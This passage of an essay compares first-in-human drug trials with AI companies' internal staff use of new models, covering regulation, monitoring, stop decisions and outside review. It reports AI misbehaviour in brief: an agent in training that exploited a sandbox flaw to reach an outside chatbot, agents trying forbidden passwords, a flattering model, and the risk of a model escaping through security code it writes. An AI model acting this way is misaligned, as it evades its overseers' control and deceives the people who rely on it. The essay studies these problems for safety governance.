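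Drugs therefore seriously harmed about one participant in 1,000. No one died in Pfizer's trials, but by the rule of three, the true death rate could still have been as high as one in 3,700. At that rate, about 27 of the more than 100,000 healthy people who join such trials each year would die. The real number is almost certainly much lower, since a single death in a phase 1 trial tends to make international news.

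The average also covers very different risks. Phase 1 includes studies of how food affects a drug that people have already taken, so many of Pfizer's volunteers were probably not the first people to take a drug. New kinds of drug may also be more dangerous than old ones. After the London trial in 2006, commentators assured the public that serious harm was rare, but the Royal Statistical Society points out that the safety record behind this claim came mainly from chemical drugs. The London drug was a monoclonal antibody, a protein made in laboratories to bind to one target in the body. Britain's regulator could find only 40 first trials of such antibodies that it had approved since May 2004. Even if all 40 had gone well, the chance of a disaster in the next one could have been as high as one in 14.

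### TGN1412 in London

On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody from the German company TeGenero that stimulates immune cells called T cells. Six received the drug and two a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) gives the dose as 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Each infusion took three to six minutes, and staff started a new one every ten minutes from 8:00 to 9:10.

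Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions. Back pain, vomiting, fever and falling blood pressure followed, as the men's immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory proteins called cytokines. Within 16 hours all six were in intensive care, with damage to their lungs and kidneys. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. *Living in LALA land* reports that some of the men suffered permanent injury.

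The schedule gave staff almost no chance to react. If the first man's headache came after the typical hour, it began at 9:00, just as the sixth man was getting the drug. A headache alone might not have stopped the trial, since it is the most common complaint in phase 1. But blood pressure fell after about four hours, which nobody could have dismissed. If staff had waited a day after dosing the first man, he would almost certainly have been the only one harmed.

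TeGenero planned to test four doses on 32 volunteers, waiting at least 14 days before moving to the next dose but only ten minutes between people on the same dose. Under the protocol, an outside laboratory was to analyse blood samples eight hours after the infusions, by which time the men were already very ill.

Two independent bodies had reviewed the plan. The medical assessor at the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), did not question the intervals between doses or the use of healthy volunteers. The local ethics committee asked about the seemingly high payment and requested an immunologist's opinion. One immunologist, writing on TeGenero's notepaper, replied that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but could not be completely excluded. The committee therefore knew that the reaction that later occurred was possible, but it did not question the plan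 to treat eight people within two hours.

The MHRA found afterwards that the manufacturer had produced the drug properly and that staff had followed the approved protocol. The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* quotes Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, who thought the agency was "covering its back". His concern was reasonable, because the agency was assessing a design it had approved. But the drug was also to blame. Low-level cytokine release in monkeys should have prompted more caution, according to *TGN1412*, and a starting dose that looked safe for monkeys was dangerously high for people. The Royal Statistical Society suspected that the root cause was a failure to investigate why the drug should affect only one kind of T cell when most T cells carry its target.

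From May 2006 the MHRA refused to approve trials of similar drugs without additional expert advice. A government-appointed group led by Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and then waiting. CORDIS reports that the group also thought drugs acting on the immune system might be better tried first on patients. The European Medicines Agency published the first version of its guideline in 2007.

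### Why one person should go first

Suppose a dose makes each person seriously ill with probability q, and that researchers wait long enough to see the illness and stop at the first case. If they treat six people together, they should expect 6q cases. If they treat one person, wait, and then treat the other five together, the expected number is

q + 5q(1 − q)

because the five take the drug only if the first person stays well. If they wait after every person, there can never be more than one case, and the expected number is 1 − (1 − q)⁶.

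| Chance of serious illness | Cases if six go together | Cases if one goes, then five | Cases if they go one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Waiting between volunteers is very effective against a reaction that most people would have, like the one in London, but practically useless against a rare one. Its main drawback is the time it takes. Dosing 12 volunteers one at a time requires 11 waits, while dosing them in six pairs, each with one person on the drug and one on a placebo, requires only five. The Royal Statistical Society saw no compelling reason to treat people simultaneously apart from speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements.

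The wait also has to be longer than the illness takes to appear, and for a new drug nobody knows how long that is.

### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474 mainly to treat pain. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. In July 2015 Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, France, began giving it to healthy volunteers. By the end of the year, 84 people had taken it without a severe adverse event, as *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (2016) reports. Some had taken 100 milligrams at once, and others 20 milligrams a day for ten days.

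On January 6, 2016, six more volunteers started on 50 milligrams a day. On the evening of January 10, after the fifth dose, one of them went to hospital seriously ill. At eight the next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose without waiting for the patient's brain scan results. Biotrial had not at first thought the drug could be responsible, according to the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written by experts appointed by ANSM, the French drug regulator. The first patient died. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms, and two of those still had trouble with memory or coordination when they left hospital.

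Nobody fell ill until the fifth dose, so treating one person and waiting a day would not have helped. If one volunteer had started a week before the rest, the other five would probably have escaped harm.

The committee thought the drug had most likely built up in the brain and damaged it by binding to something other than the intended enzyme. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators later also concluded that the toxicity was specific to BIA 10-2474, and that hundreds of people have taken similar drugs without such reactions. The animal studies gave no clear reason to keep the drug from people, although it had looked less safe in animals than its rivals.

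Evidence from the earlier volunteers should have changed the plan. Animal data suggested that it would take 10 to 40 milligrams to block the enzyme completely in people, but 5 milligrams nearly did so. Higher doses could therefore add little benefit, and they made the drug more likely to bind to something else. Biotrial still kept the planned maximum of 100 milligrams. The daily dose doubled at each step from 2.5 to 20 milligrams, then rose two and a half times to 50 milligrams, so the largest increase came when the danger was greatest. When the 50-milligram cohort started, Biotrial's latest measurements of drug levels in the blood came from the 10-milligram cohort, two steps earlier.

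The stopping rule was also weak. The protocol required Biotrial to end the trial if four of the eight people in a cohort could not tolerate the treatment, but two of the eight were on a placebo, so in practice the threshold was four of the six who took the drug. All of this complied with the rules of the time. The committee criticized "the supremacy of rules over common sense" and recommended smaller dose increases near the top of the range, more recent data before each increase, and an end to dosing whole cohorts at once.

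The European guideline, revised in 2017 and in force since February 2018, includes much of this. One person in every cohort should be dosed first, including in repeated-dose cohorts, unless the developer can justify an exception. Developers must set a maximum exposure beforehand and review the previous cohort's data before raising the dose. Dosing has to stop if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that is at least possibly due to the drug. If a safety problem emerges, participants must hear about it before their next dose.

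A limit of one possible case is far stricter than a limit of four of eight, but somebody still has to accept that the drug might be the cause. In London this was obvious. If six of the eight men had fallen ill for some unrelated reason, the chance that they would be exactly the six on the drug was one in 28. Doctors were much surer than that figure suggests, because healthy men don't develop organ failure after an infusion of salt water. In Rennes only one person fell ill at first, and that illness might have been unrelated to the drug. Giving the drug to one person first makes such doubt more common, so the method works only if researchers stop while they are still unsure.

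### What patients reveal later

A drug that passes phase 1 may still not work. Companies have developed more than ten drugs of the same type as BIA 10-2474, and by 2016 none had reached the market, in many cases because they were not effective enough. Phase 1 volunteers tolerated a Pfizer drug of this type well, but its benefits in phase 2 were disappointing. Across the industry, about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 wins approval. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, at less than a third.

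Patients may react differently from healthy volunteers. They are often older, take other medicines and clear drugs more slowly, and their disease can change how much of a drug's target is in the body. A drug that a healthy 25-year-old clears overnight could build up in someone with failing kidneys.

A trial's size and duration both matter, so researchers often count patient-years, the number of people multiplied by how long each takes the drug. The repeated-dose part of the Rennes trial would have given 36 people the drug for ten days each, or about one patient-year. Most of the main trials behind American approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. A trial at both limits would total 500 patient-years. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 patient-years would have about a 39% chance of appearing in such a trial, and one that takes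 two years to develop would not appear.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) tracked safety events after approval for the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports 123 events affecting 32% of the drugs: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years (Medical Xpress, 2017). Events were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved through its accelerated route. This may be because less evidence before approval leaves more to discover afterwards, but these drugs may also be riskier.

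The FDA usually added a warning and left the drug on sale because its benefits still seemed to outweigh the harm. These figures therefore don't mean that a third of approvals were mistakes. The count also depends on which safety actions are included. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. By their definition, the figure would be at most 12 of the 52.

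### How staff use of AI compares

Staff use of an AI model is closer to a late drug trial than to phase 1 in total exposure. If 5,000 employees use a model for six weeks, they accumulate about 575 user-years, more than in most of the trials that support a drug's approval. But those trials enrol patients who need the drug, and usually compare them with people who don't get it. A staff trial usually has neither the intended users nor a comparison group, so its size is less useful than it looks.

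Outside bodies must review a drug trial before the first dose, whereas Anthropic's own specialists carried out the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. Outside review does not guarantee safety, as the London trial showed. But about three weeks after that trial, the MHRA released the protocol and its own assessment, so statisticians with no stake in the drug could identify questions nobody had asked. Outsiders can examine only what an AI company publishes of its internal review.

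Outsiders can also stop a drug trial. The MHRA suspended the London trial's authorisation the next day, but that was too late to protect anyone in it. In Rennes the people who needed to act were on site, and they gave another dose. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar decision when they let the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in continue after an alert. In both cases the people in charge had a warning sign and a harmless explanation for it. A rule like the European one would have required them to stop if the sign might be serious. Such a rule would often make an AI company stop work needlessly if its monitors raise many false alarms, but the company could apply it only to the most severe kinds of incident.

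AI companies sometimes increase exposure in steps, as Anthropic did when it moved from a small test group to wider staff use. Letting one person or machine go first would catch obvious faults like the one in the CrowdStrike file, but not the behaviour that worried Anthropic most in Mythos Preview, which appeared too rarely for a single user to encounter in a day.

A step is much harder to define for an AI system than for a drug. Fifty milligrams is two and a half times 20, and researchers can measure how much of the drug reaches the blood, though the researchers in Rennes still misjudged the last step. An AI company can raise the number of users, the hours an agent works without supervision or the systems it can reach, but these don't combine into a single measure. Permissions are probably the closest equivalent to a dose, since they limit what a model can damage, but nobody can say whether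 giving an agent access to email is a small step or a very large one.

The product may also change during testing. Phase 3 patients take the same active substance as the phase 1 volunteers did, but Anthropic retrained Mythos Preview several times while staff were using it. Retraining let the company correct faults, which chemists can rarely do with a drug, but it also meant that some of the evidence from staff was about versions that nobody outside the company would use.

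Healthy volunteers and AI staff are both poor stand-ins for the people who later use the drugs or AI systems. Drug developers therefore test on patients before they sell a drug. AI companies can test with outside partners and replay public conversations, but the partners tend to be organisations with technical staff, and the replays don't capture how users change.

The comparison between drug trials and employee testing of AI is weakest on who gets hurt. A drug mostly affects the person who takes it, so researchers know whom to watch. If they treat people one at a time and wait long enough after each, at most one falls ill before they stop. An AI agent's first user may be happy with its work while it damages the records of a company the user has never heard of. To get the same protection, an AI company would have to watch every outside system the agent could reach, or block its access to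 them. Otherwise a single employee could start an agent that harms thousands of people before anyone notices.

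## Rules, checks and alternatives for the internal stage

Unlike a drug developer, which needs outside approval before anyone takes the first dose, an AI company mostly decides for itself when staff may start using a new model, what the model may access and when the use has to stop. Governments have begun to require reports on these decisions, but they still leave the decisions to the company.

### OpenAI's three stages

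In November 2026, OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move. Each stage has different safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the model works in a sandbox without internet access because OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet and the company's Slack channels, source code and internal infrastructure.

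OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company replays old coding sessions, tests whether the model gets around restrictions, and checks how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving. For example, a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Staff get the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public. Those who use the coding agent Codex generally also need a tool that sends actions that look risky back to them. OpenAI monitors everything the model does at this stage and watches especially for confidential data leaving the company.

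These rules largely address the complaint that internal models have weaker safeguards than public ones. But in OpenAI's scheme, outside organisations test the most capable models only before public release. People outside the company are exposed as soon as a model leaves the sandbox, so this test comes one stage too late to protect them.

OpenAI has also proposed writing a safety case before continuing any frontier training run that works by trial and error. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such documents an "aspirational north star", so they are still mostly a plan.

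### How other companies compare

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, published survey answers from OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.ai. One company had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same effort as for external deployment. Only one said it logged all internal use and kept the logs for at least 30 days. OpenAI said its outside safety tests had finished after broad internal deployment. It also said it would add safeguards during development once a model reached, or seemed likely to reach, "Critical" capability, and that it had no such model. By August 2026 it was warning that Astra might reach that level in cyberattacks.

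Anthropic's published policy is more specific about reporting on internal models than about when their use is permitted. Its risk reports have to cover an internal model if the company thinks the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Google DeepMind's framework describes safeguards for important internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. These safeguards are examples, so it's unclear which ones the company has to use.

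Meta is harder to compare because the survey does not include its answers. Its 2025 framework allowed only a core research team to use models rated high risk. This rule restricts who uses a model but not what the model does for them.

All of these rules are voluntary to some degree, and companies can rewrite them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies had weakened important commitments by July 2026. Anthropic ranked first in the institute's index that month with a C+.

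### Did Anthropic report on Mythos Preview in time?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is dated February 24, 2026, the day staff first got access to Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and an extra discussion of a new model in two cases. If Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, it had to publish the discussion, and the policy mentioned no delay. If it determined that an internal model posed significant extra risk, it had 30 days to publish. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after staff began using the model.

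*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks by April 7. Anthropic's system card cited the public-deployment rule when explaining the risk discussion. If giving the model to about 40 more organisations counted as public deployment, giving it to some of the world's largest software companies earlier should have counted too.

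One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that an ordinary member of the public can get the model, and that Anthropic might have copied the system card's wording from an earlier card. This is probably the more natural reading, but it would mean that Anthropic's policy did not cover a model released to only a few outsiders, which would be an odd gap for a company that often releases models that way.

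According to the post, the case about staff use is much less clear. The discussion was late only if Anthropic had determined before March 8 that Mythos Preview posed significant extra risk. It isn't known whether the company ever did. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which doesn't settle whether the increase was significant.

The rule is a bigger problem than the possible breach, because it set no deadline for the determination. A company could use a risky model internally for a year without being late. The post's author doubts that the details matter much for the risk of catastrophe, but thinks that a company that can't follow its own checklist will struggle with harder judgements. A better rule would start the 30 days when staff get access, so that a slow determination couldn't delay the deadline.

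### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use, but only the Californian ones are in force.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From the start of 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models; the code binds only signatories |
| Regular reporting on internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | The same | A description of how the company uses the model, including to develop other models |
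| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

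Neither law defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out. It is therefore unclear whether six weeks of use by 50 engineers would count. Delaney and colleagues add that the laws require a company to follow its plan but set no minimum standard for it, so a company can comply with a plan that promises little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its plan under SB 53, covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", when a model might circumvent oversight.

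The EU's AI Act probably covers internal use, though indirectly. It applies when a company puts a system into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper argue that the Act covers a general-purpose model once its developer builds it into such a system, as almost any company would do to give its staff a coding agent. Delaney and colleagues are more cautious, because the Act has no explicit statement that its duties for general-purpose models extend to internal use.

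A bigger weakness is that internal models can change every day. In one example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February retraining it and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, but the company can treat every change as too small to report. The state eventually receives the next summary, but not the underlying test data. A regulator who doubts the summary has no independent way to check it. New York will at least have a register of developers, but it won't show which models they have in-house.

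These duties would not necessarily have helped Services Australia, which waited 83 days to hear about the breach of its Medicare portal. The deadlines apply only to serious incidents as each law defines them. The reports go to the authorities, so a company could meet every deadline without telling the owner of the damaged system.

Delaney and colleagues want a fuller report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would assess means, motive and opportunity, both for the model and for employees who might misuse it. For the model, the company would describe its capabilities, any signs that it pursues its own goals, and the systems it can access. The company would share details of its safeguards against employees confidentially with regulators, because publishing them might help a thief. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence,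 but it still depends on the company's own data.

### Who can stop a model

OpenAI can now halt its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Reaching the decision can take much longer. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training found a flaw in the sandbox and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the job.

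OpenAI has since automated this decision, so a job stops if a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet. The same rule can't work for staff use, because those agents need the internet to do their work. Somebody has to judge which of their thousands of connections are dangerous, as the on-call staff did in June when they let the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in continue.

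The people who judge the risk usually work for the company, and many own part of it. Suppose a week's pause would cost the company $10 million in lost work, and continuing carries a 1% chance of an incident that costs the company $200 million and outsiders $2 billion. The expected cost of continuing is $2 million to the company but $22 million in total. A manager who counts only the company's losses will continue, even if they are honest and estimate the risk correctly.

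OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee is further from the daily pressure to release products, but it can hardly meet in the middle of the night to decide whether to stop an agent. A company could let any on-call engineer stop a model, and require someone outside the product team to approve a restart. The company would lose some work to mistaken pauses, but engineers could act to prevent harm without having to persuade anyone first.

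Companies have a mixed record of acting on warnings. OpenAI paused its long-running model after staff use revealed new failures, and Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training. But OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. Companies seem to act more reliably on a clear incident in a log than on someone's impression that a model is slightly off.

### What protects staff who object

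Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This gives staff a way to raise problems, but disclosing an incident doesn't by itself stop the model.

SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for concerns and to give monthly updates on how they are handling each concern. The law's special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only uses the model may not qualify, and a contractor probably doesn't. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in the RAISE Act.

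Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticises California's SB 53 for protecting only people who report a "catastrophic risk", meaning a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report their company's violations of SB 53 itself, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. But much of what staff notice is neither catastrophic nor illegal. An employee who worries that a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it would have to rely mostly on the company's goodwill.

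None of this clearly protects someone who refuses to use the model. A company could provide that protection without waiting for a new law by letting staff keep using the previous model while it investigates their objection.

### Monitoring every session

In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues that companies should log all internal use of frontier models, search the logs for signs of deception and follow up on what they find. Like METR, he compares powerful models to pathogens. Staff may ask a model to write the security code that is supposed to contain it, so an unnoticed fault could let the model escape. Adler expects that as models improve, companies will need systems that can step in while the model is still working.

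Adler's case is strong because employees can't report behavior they don't see. Someone who leaves an agent running may never learn that it tried forbidden passwords before finishing the job. OpenAI now says it monitors all internal use in which a model has tools, which goes beyond Adler's minimum if the company also follows up properly.

Monitoring has drawbacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used during development, though that figure may not apply to staff use. Staff also lose privacy and may become less candid.

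False alarms are another problem. Suppose staff run 100,000 sessions a day, one session contains serious misbehaviour, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. Reviewers would get about 100 false alerts for each real one. At ten minutes per alert, checking them would take about 17 hours a day. A company can easily afford that, but the reviewers will spend nearly all their time concluding that nothing is wrong, much as Uber's safety operators did.

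### Other ways to run the first stage

A company can also change who takes part, what the model may do and who checks the results. Each change improves one thing and usually makes another worse.

| Design | Evidence gained | Exposure | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers only | Fewer people, mostly enthusiasts | Somewhat lower | Better for staff, no better for outsiders |
| Restricted permissions | Little about actions the model can't take | Much lower for outsiders | Better for both |
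| Stepwise access | Obvious faults early, rare ones late | Low at first | The first users bear the most uncertainty |
| Independent review | A check on the company's conclusions | Unchanged unless reviewers can stop the model | Outsiders gain a partial representative |
| Partners alongside staff | New tasks and systems | Higher, since more organisations are at risk | Partners agree, but their customers may not know |
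| Paid panels | Harms that depend on missing groups | Moves to people who may be vulnerable | Good only with real consent and care |

If only 2,000 of 5,000 employees volunteer, a trial without any harm can rule out harm rates above 0.15%, compared with 0.06% if all 5,000 take part. That is a fairly small loss, so a company that says it needs everyone to take part for safety reasons should explain why.

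Restricting permissions reduces exposure most directly. An agent that can draft emails but not send them may still promise a researcher travel money that nobody has approved, but the company can see the mistake and the researcher never receives the email. The company can't see what happens when another system answers the agent, so it has to widen permissions eventually. It would do better to widen them one at a time, because if staff got access to a new model, a browser and the production database on the same day, nobody could easily tell which change had caused a problem.

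Outside partners bring tasks that staff don't have, but they can add a lot of risk. The launch partners for Mythos Preview run much of the world's computing, so a reckless agent at one of them might affect more strangers than an agent at Anthropic would. A smaller partner with replaceable systems would be safer, and might tell Anthropic more about ordinary customers.

Panels are the only design in the table that directly addresses missing user groups. In the earlier example, a harm strikes one in 1,000 people in a group that makes up 2% of the public. A company would need about 3,000 members of the group for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and it would have to recruit about 150,000 people at random from the public to get that many. Recruiting the group directly is far cheaper, but it deliberately exposes the people most likely to be harmed. This could be reasonable for people who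 speak a less common language or use old phones. It would be indefensible for people in a suicidal crisis, and the company should use clinicians' tests and replayed conversations instead.

### Reviewers inside the company

Independent review has recently moved beyond proposals. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months, partly to examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Another, the research organisation Transluce, will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

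OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The interview rule prevents a misinformed employee from misleading the public, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people who use the model every day.

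Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also thinks the work of a third assessor, Goodfire, looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Still, evaluators who can read internal records and publish criticism are a clear improvement on a company describing its own model. Apollo has announced only powers to investigate and publish, so if it finds something alarming, OpenAI still decides whether staff keep using the model.

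### How long staff should have a model to themselves

More time lets staff find more faults, but each extra week usually reveals less than the one before, and staff will never find faults they can't trigger. Suppose a serious fault turns up in staff use at random, on average once every six weeks. The company then has a 63% chance of seeing it within six weeks, 86% within 12 and 95% within 18.

During the internal stage, the company gets further ahead of everyone else. If AI doubled the pace of research inside the company, as in the calculation by Stix and colleagues, a six-month internal stage could leave the public behind by what used to be a year of progress.

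*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, argues that companies shouldn't delay releasing a model unless they also slow its development and internal use. Its main concern is a model that helps build its own successor. If the first model is misaligned, or serves a small group of people, it could pass its goals on to a much more powerful successor. A check before public release would come too late to prevent this. Release also lets outside researchers study the model, gives defenders better tools and spreads power more widely.

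The post's author accepts that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term, since a model that helps people make biological weapons does more harm if more people have it. Public release also lets competitors copy a model or use it for their own research, which could speed up the whole field. The author thinks the benefits of release outweigh this, but calls that a guess. Delaying release might also make it politically easier to delay internal use later.

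The argument is much stronger for models that do AI research than for a model that staff use only to answer emails and fix ordinary bugs, since that barely affects the next model. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation on AI research use in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggesting that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Staff could presumably still use the model for other work in the meantime.

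Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Mythos Preview after a check that lasted only 24 hours. A 60-day wait would leave time for a review as long as Transluce's, though not for one as long as Apollo's. A 90-day wait would roughly match the reporting period under SB 53, so regulators could get a summary before the model influenced its successor. But somebody would have to define "much stronger", and a company could avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps.

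*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the best policy for models that can nearly automate AI research would be to release them publicly before the company uses them for that research at all. Staff would then no longer be the first to use the models for the purpose that most worries the author. The public would bear some of the risks earlier, but it would also have a chance to learn what the models do before the company used them to build stronger ones.
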